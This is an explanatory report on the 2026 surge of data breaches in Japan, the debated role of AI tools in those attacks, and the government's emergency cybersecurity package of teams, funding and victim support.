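Cyberattacks began to rise in the summer. Macnica, a Japanese IT company, counted 119 from January to 6 October, compared with 86 in all of 2025, according to *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (Martins, 2026). Macnica dated 68% of the 2026 attacks to July or later, which means about 38 came in the first half of the year, slightly below the pace of 2025, and about 81 in the next fourteen weeks.

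In September the government disclosed unauthorised access to its Government Solution Service (GSS), an office system that ministries share. ITmedia NEWS reported that by 9 October the National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) was warning organisations that an attack could come at any time. On the same day Masaaki Taira, who heads the ruling party's cybersecurity headquarters, declared "a state of emergency in cyber space", and his party called for a government task force.

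Martins lists three of the larger cases known by 23 October. The railway company JR East lost 1.67 million email addresses. Attackers took many scanned driving licences from the car rental company Times Car. The cloud provider IDC Frontier reported a ransomware attack, which may be connected with data leaks at hundreds of other businesses.

An attacker broke into a foreign-exchange trading service run by the IT company GMO Internet Group, and some customers found transactions in their accounts that they did not recognise. GMO's chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, said the company had received a demand for $50 million in cryptocurrency and had not paid, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Takaichi Orders Cybersecurity Measures as Attacks Grow* (2026). The attacker's deadline was 21 October.

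On 28 October Sony Life Insurance, the discount chain Don Quijote, the video game publisher Bandai Namco Entertainment, and Kyushu University and its hospital also said that personal data might have leaked. Two days later Muji operator Ryohin Keikaku, the restaurant chain Matsuya Foods and All Nippon Airways reported possible leaks, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

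Companies continued to disclose breaches after the emergency package. In November the household goods maker Iris Ohyama announced that attackers had broken into its online shopping platform and exposed data on 7.7 million customers, including some encrypted passwords. TechRadar's *Another huge data breach hits a major Japanese company* reports that it had to close a shopping site temporarily. By 1 December the news app SmartNews had issued a second notice about a break-in, saying that more data might have leaked than it had first reported.

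Repairs also caused disruption. SoftBank, a mobile phone company, stopped sending disaster and evacuation alerts to phones for 88 hours while it dealt with flaws in the programming language PHP, according to 日本時事新聞. It restored the full alert service on the night of 26 October.

Many companies lost data held by outside providers. A private survey published on 6 December found a surge in breaches through outsourced services such as platforms for sending bulk email, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026). A company can lose customer data this way even if it has patched all its own machines.

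### What the privacy regulator's count measures

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Xinhua. The average from April to August was about 190 a month.

| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
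| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

These figures are from Xinhua, except the one for April to August, which is the total of 2,094 since April minus the later reports. The daily rate in early October was about five times the rate in September and fifteen times the rate for the previous fiscal year.

These are counts of reports, which companies file after they discover a breach. An attacker may have been inside a company's system since the summer, so the rise in October does not prove that attacks rose fivefold that month. News coverage probably also led companies to search their records and find older break-ins. If one attack on a supplier exposes the data of two hundred clients, the regulator may receive two hundred reports.

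In other ways the count is too low, because it leaves out financial and telecommunications companies and undiscovered breaches. Macnica's separate count suggests that the increase was real, but it ends on 6 October, before most of the period when reports rose fastest.

The regulator also put the number of people affected since April at about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population. The total can exceed the population because someone whose data leaked from a shop, an airline and an insurer is counted three times. Six breaches each exposed data on more than 10 million people, together making up at least 60 million, or nearly a quarter of the total. The total is a poor guide to harm because a leaked email address counts the same as a scanned driving licence, which a criminal could use to open a bank account.

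None of the regulator's figures shows how many attackers used AI.

### How much of it was due to AI

In the week before Takaichi's order of 26 October, the information security business of Japan's GMO said that attackers had used Artex, a Chinese AI tool, in several recent hacks of Japanese companies, according to Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*. Artex's developer designed it to help organisations test their own defences, but attackers can also use the weak points it finds.

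GMO's analysts see many attacks, and their group was a target, so they were well placed to recognise the tool. But they sell security services, so they have an interest in drawing attention to new threats. Their finding covers only "several" cases, a small share of the more than 2,000 breaches reported since April.

The other evidence about Japan is inference. On 5 November the NCO warned businesses that attackers were very likely using AI to research targets and break in. It thought they might be combining several weaknesses that each looked minor, 日本時事新聞 reported. The Financial Services Agency had warned banks in May to expect attacks on low-severity flaws. Skilled human attackers can also combine minor weaknesses, so the pattern alone does not prove that AI was involved. An expert quoted by ITmedia NEWS on 8 October thought it would be stranger if the attackers were not using AI. This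 is plausible, but it is a judgement about attackers in general and does not identify any particular case.

Some press accounts went beyond the evidence. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) described many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools". Japan's financial regulator warned banks not to accept driving licences from people opening accounts, and Martins linked this warning to reports that hackers had used AI against nine banks. The Reuters story behind those reports is about South Korea, so it is not evidence of attacks on Japanese banks.

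In the emergency package, ministers wrote that many victims or their contractors had neglected basic precautions by leaving known vulnerabilities unpatched, configuring websites badly or paying too little attention to security when developing apps. The software developer Jxck, in *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身* (2026), likewise thought that many of the attacks had succeeded because of poor design and outdated software, and that only some seemed to have needed AI.

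AI can play a large role in attacks that exploit ordinary mistakes. Suppose that one website in twenty has a serious mistake and that a person needs a day to check each site. In a month of twenty working days, that person would find about one way in. Software that checks fifty sites a day would find about fifty, without discovering any new kind of mistake. The ministers made a similar point when they wrote that AI lets attackers exploit such gaps quickly and on a large scale.

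British evidence supports this explanation. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It based this on its own observations and was not investigating the Japanese cases, but the timing and the kinds of weakness match.

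AI therefore probably increased the number of successful attacks on Japan, though nobody can yet say by how much. The evidence does not show that the attackers needed a model as capable as Claude Mythos, or that they relied mainly on zero-days. The regulator's count of 830 reports ended on 16 October, and the fixes for the critical PHP flaws that alarmed the government came out on 21 October. Those flaws could explain the reports only if attackers knew of them before the fixes were released.

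### The order of 26 October

On Monday 26 October, Takaichi held the first meeting of a new group of ministers on cybersecurity. She told them to compile an emergency package, including funding, by the end of the following week. She also asked Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, to work with allies and international organisations to identify the source of the attacks.

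GMO had asked the government two days earlier to help neutralise the source of the attacks on it. The request was an early test of the new active cyber defence powers, which had been in force for less than four weeks. Takaichi told the meeting that the government would choose from a full range of countermeasures, "including taking steps to access and neutralize the threat". She gave no details and did not say whether the police or the Self-Defense Forces had begun such an operation.

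Disabling a server would not have recovered the stolen data, because the attackers could have kept a copy of the customer database on a machine that never connects to the internet. The powers are more useful while an attack is under way, for instance if the attackers are still using the same server to break into other companies.

### The money

The Cabinet approved the reserve spending on the morning of 6 November, and the ministers adopted the package that evening. The spending was not much more than the attacker demanded from GMO alone. It came to ¥9,959,133,000, or about $63 million, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府、サイバー対策に予備費約100億円 デジタル庁分の9割は不正アクセスを受けたGSS向け* (2026).

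Jxck gives the finance ministry's breakdown. About ¥4.1 billion is for police equipment, ¥3.8 billion for the security of the Digital Agency's systems and ¥2 billion for using AI to check important government systems for vulnerabilities. Of the Digital Agency's share, ¥3.45 billion, or about a third of all the emergency money, is for strengthening GSS, the shared office system that attackers had entered.

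These three items use up nearly all of the reserve money, and none is for helping companies after an attack. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, in *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026), Takaichi described the ¥10 billion as the amount the government needed immediately and asked the finance minister and other ministers to secure funding for the whole package.

### Testing systems with AI

The package has four parts: basic precautions, information and investigation, the response to attacks, and support for victims. The first part includes the "top gun" team, which the industry ministry was to set up by the end of November at the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA). The week before Takaichi's order, Ryosei Akazawa, the economy minister, had announced a plan for such a team of "white hat" hackers, who look for weaknesses in order to fix them.

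The team's main work is penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission and report how they got in. Such a test can uncover a badly configured website that a search of the program's code would miss. The team will use highly capable AI models and develop testing tools. It will also train private security firms and give them a place to test with AI, so they can help many more companies than the team could alone.

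Officials also promised to consider whether the team's members can be trusted. A tester who examines many organisations will learn how to break into a good number of them.

The interior ministry is to arrange a support team with specialist companies to help local governments check their systems using AI models. Central government bodies are to complete their own vulnerability checks earlier than planned.

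The government also wants companies to delete personal data they no longer need, which would leave attackers less to steal. The privacy regulator aims to revise its data protection guidelines in January 2027. FNN's *「サイバー救援隊」を政府が新設へ* (2026) reported that the government would encourage companies to check customers' identities with the My Number card, Japan's national identity card. A company can verify the electronic certificate in the card's chip without storing a picture of a driving licence, the kind of record attackers took from Times Car.

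### Threat intelligence and the police investigation

Officials want the NCO to receive more information about attacks, and sooner. They will ask security companies and cloud providers, which see attacks on many customers at once, to join the public-private council that began work in October. IPA and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology will help with analysis.

Takaichi added several longer-term tasks on 6 November. She asked Furukawa to consider revising the active cyber defence law, and she wanted a system that would let the NCO detect and analyse suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already can for government bodies. Officials are to study how other major countries do this. They are also to examine supply chain risks for IT systems and equipment, led by the National Security Secretariat.

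On the same day, the head of the National Police Agency ordered a joint investigation by all prefectural police forces and the Kanto Regional Police Bureau. According to *AIにはAIで対抗を* (會原, 2026), the investigation covers large leaks of personal data that have come to light since 1 January 2026 and in which attackers used advanced techniques. It is headquartered in the bureau's special cyber investigation department. A second joint investigation, into the attack on GMO, is based at the Metropolitan Police Department in Tokyo.

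If one group attacked companies in ten prefectures, each prefecture's police might see only a small part of the group's activity. A joint investigation can compare server addresses, malicious programs and ransom messages from all ten cases. It could also produce better evidence on the use of AI, for instance if police seize an attacker's computer and find the instructions given to a model.

### The rescue teams

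The government plans several teams for different stages of an attack, as 日本時事新聞 explains:

- The Outreach Team contacts organisations that seem to be at risk, checks their precautions and arranges searches for intruders. It started work inside the NCO on 27 November.
- The public-private cyber rescue squad will send specialists to a victim that asks for help, if the need is especially urgent. The government plans to set up its secretariat during the fiscal year that ends in March 2027.
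- The Joint Response Team will deal with attacks that threaten lives, national security or the economy. It will include officials from the NCO, the relevant ministry, the police, the defence ministry and the Self-Defense Forces, and will go in only with the victim's consent. It should also start work during this fiscal year.
- The Fast Forensic Force, a new police unit, will preserve logs and other evidence soon after an attack.

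Smaller companies are to use an existing service in which private security firms help with the first response. The government will expand it to cover recovery and backups.

The order in which these teams work matters because a victim that wipes and reinstalls a server may restore service quickly but destroy the record of how the attacker got in. If the police arrive early enough to copy the logs, the company can begin repairs without losing the evidence. The Joint Response Team should also spare the victim from answering the same questions from several ministries.

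### Help for victims

The government opened a website on 30 October listing contact points for victims. Companies can go to the police, IPA, small business advice centres or the ministry in charge of their industry. Individuals start with their local consumer affairs centre, which directs them to the right office. Jxck thought these contact points might be the most important part of the package, because many businesses don't know whom to call when an attack begins.

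A more contentious measure would have internet providers block websites that display stolen personal data. Jiji Press, in *Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026), reported that the government planned to speed up discussions on this. Blocking could make it harder for casual users to find a victim's address or phone number, but it would do less to stop criminals, who can use a foreign connection or pass copies of the data to one another. Providers would also have to check which sites their customers are trying to reach, which may conflict with the secrecy of communications.

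### The package beside the July plan

Ministers had promised several of these measures in July or begun them under Project YATA-Shield. The package made some of them more definite and added a good deal about what happens after a break-in.

| Subject | Second AI Basic Plan, 14 July | Emergency package, 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of government systems | Inspect critical systems with frontier AI; no budget or deadline | Earlier checks, with about ¥2 billion |
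| Checks of other systems | Alerts to infrastructure operators and software makers | "Top gun" team at IPA; AI-assisted checks for local governments |
| Specialists | Support for training | Training of security firms by the "top gun" team |
| Foreign partners | Closer work with foreign agencies and AI developers | The same, with more emphasis on joint investigations |
| Sharing information | Japan AISI to help share information in a crisis | Security and cloud companies to join the public-private council |
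| Searching for intruders | Not in the cyber items | Manual and detection tools by about the end of 2026 |
| Police | Better ability to deal with AI-related incidents | About ¥4.1 billion for equipment; new forensic unit; joint investigation |
| Response teams | Not in the cyber items | Outreach, rescue and joint response teams |
| Victims and leaked data | Not in the cyber items | Contact points, deletion of unneeded data, possible blocking of websites |

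The package most clearly continues earlier work in its checks of government systems, which had begun by June and which the July plan called for. By November, ministers wanted the checks done sooner and had found money for them. The search for intruders also comes from an earlier policy, which ministers adopted on 31 July, but there is now a date for the manual and tools.

The new teams respond to incidents, whereas in July the government concentrated on finding and repairing flaws before attackers could use them. It had asked organisations to prepare for incidents but had not promised to send teams when they happened. By November hundreds of organisations were reporting breaches, and many could not wait for better software.

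The deadlines also make the package easier to check than the plan. Ministers promised the Outreach Team by the end of November and met that deadline. Outsiders can check whether they also meet the deadlines for the search tools at the end of December and the other teams in March.

### Victims outside the 15 sectors

The government aimed its May alert mainly at operators in 15 critical infrastructure sectors. Those sectors include railways (JR East), aviation (All Nippon Airways), finance (Sony Life), medicine (Kyushu University's hospital) and government services (GSS).

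But Don Quijote, Muji, Matsuya, Bandai Namco, Times Car and Iris Ohyama belong to none of the sectors, and neither does Kyushu University, apart from its hospital. These organisations can hold as much personal data as a bank, but a shop's failure doesn't threaten the country the way a power cut does, so the government had little reason to list them as critical infrastructure. IDC Frontier is harder to classify, but many of the businesses that depended on it were probably outside the sectors.

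The new reporting duties have a similar gap. A retailer that loses customer data reports to the privacy regulator, but does not have to report to the NCO under the active cyber defence law. The law's reporting system would therefore have missed most of the surge in cases that the regulator saw. Inviting cloud providers into the council may help, because they can see attacks on customers of every kind.

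Belonging to one of the 15 sectors did not prevent a leak either. JR East did not need the 1.67 million leaked email addresses to run its trains, and a company that protects its signalling carefully may protect its marketing database less well. Several parts of the package, such as the "top gun" team, the rescue squad and the advice on deleting data, apply to organisations in any industry. These are probably more relevant to the autumn's victims than another alert to the 15 sectors would have been.

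### Criticism and the government's answers

The ruling party asked for a task force 17 days before ministers first met. The day after that meeting, opposition politician Yuichiro Tamaki argued that the active cyber defence system might already be obsolete. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said on 30 October that the government was taking the situation "very seriously". Takaichi partly accepted Tamaki's point when she gave the instruction to consider revising the law.

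Jxck praised the package for putting basic precautions first but found the new teams confusing, because they have similar names and it was unclear what skills their members would have or how much help they would give. Jxck thought dividing the work made some sense, since it had become too large for one body and the NCO could at least coordinate it.

Furukawa announced the launch of the Outreach Team on 27 November. Asked about it, he said it would have only a few dozen members because it was part of the NCO, and because the organisations it visited also needed staff to receive it. He said the team would choose which organisations to contact "for various reasons", look for suspicious emails and faults in websites and systems, and check whether each organisation was managing its vulnerabilities. He wanted organisations to become better at defending themselves.

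A few dozen people can visit only a small share of the organisations at risk, so it matters which ones the government chooses. 日本時事新聞 points out that the government has not published its criteria, the number of visits it expects or what it will do with the results. The government also has not said whether an organisation can refuse a visit, or how a company can confirm that a call comes from the NCO. Without a way to check, an attacker could pretend to be a member of the team.
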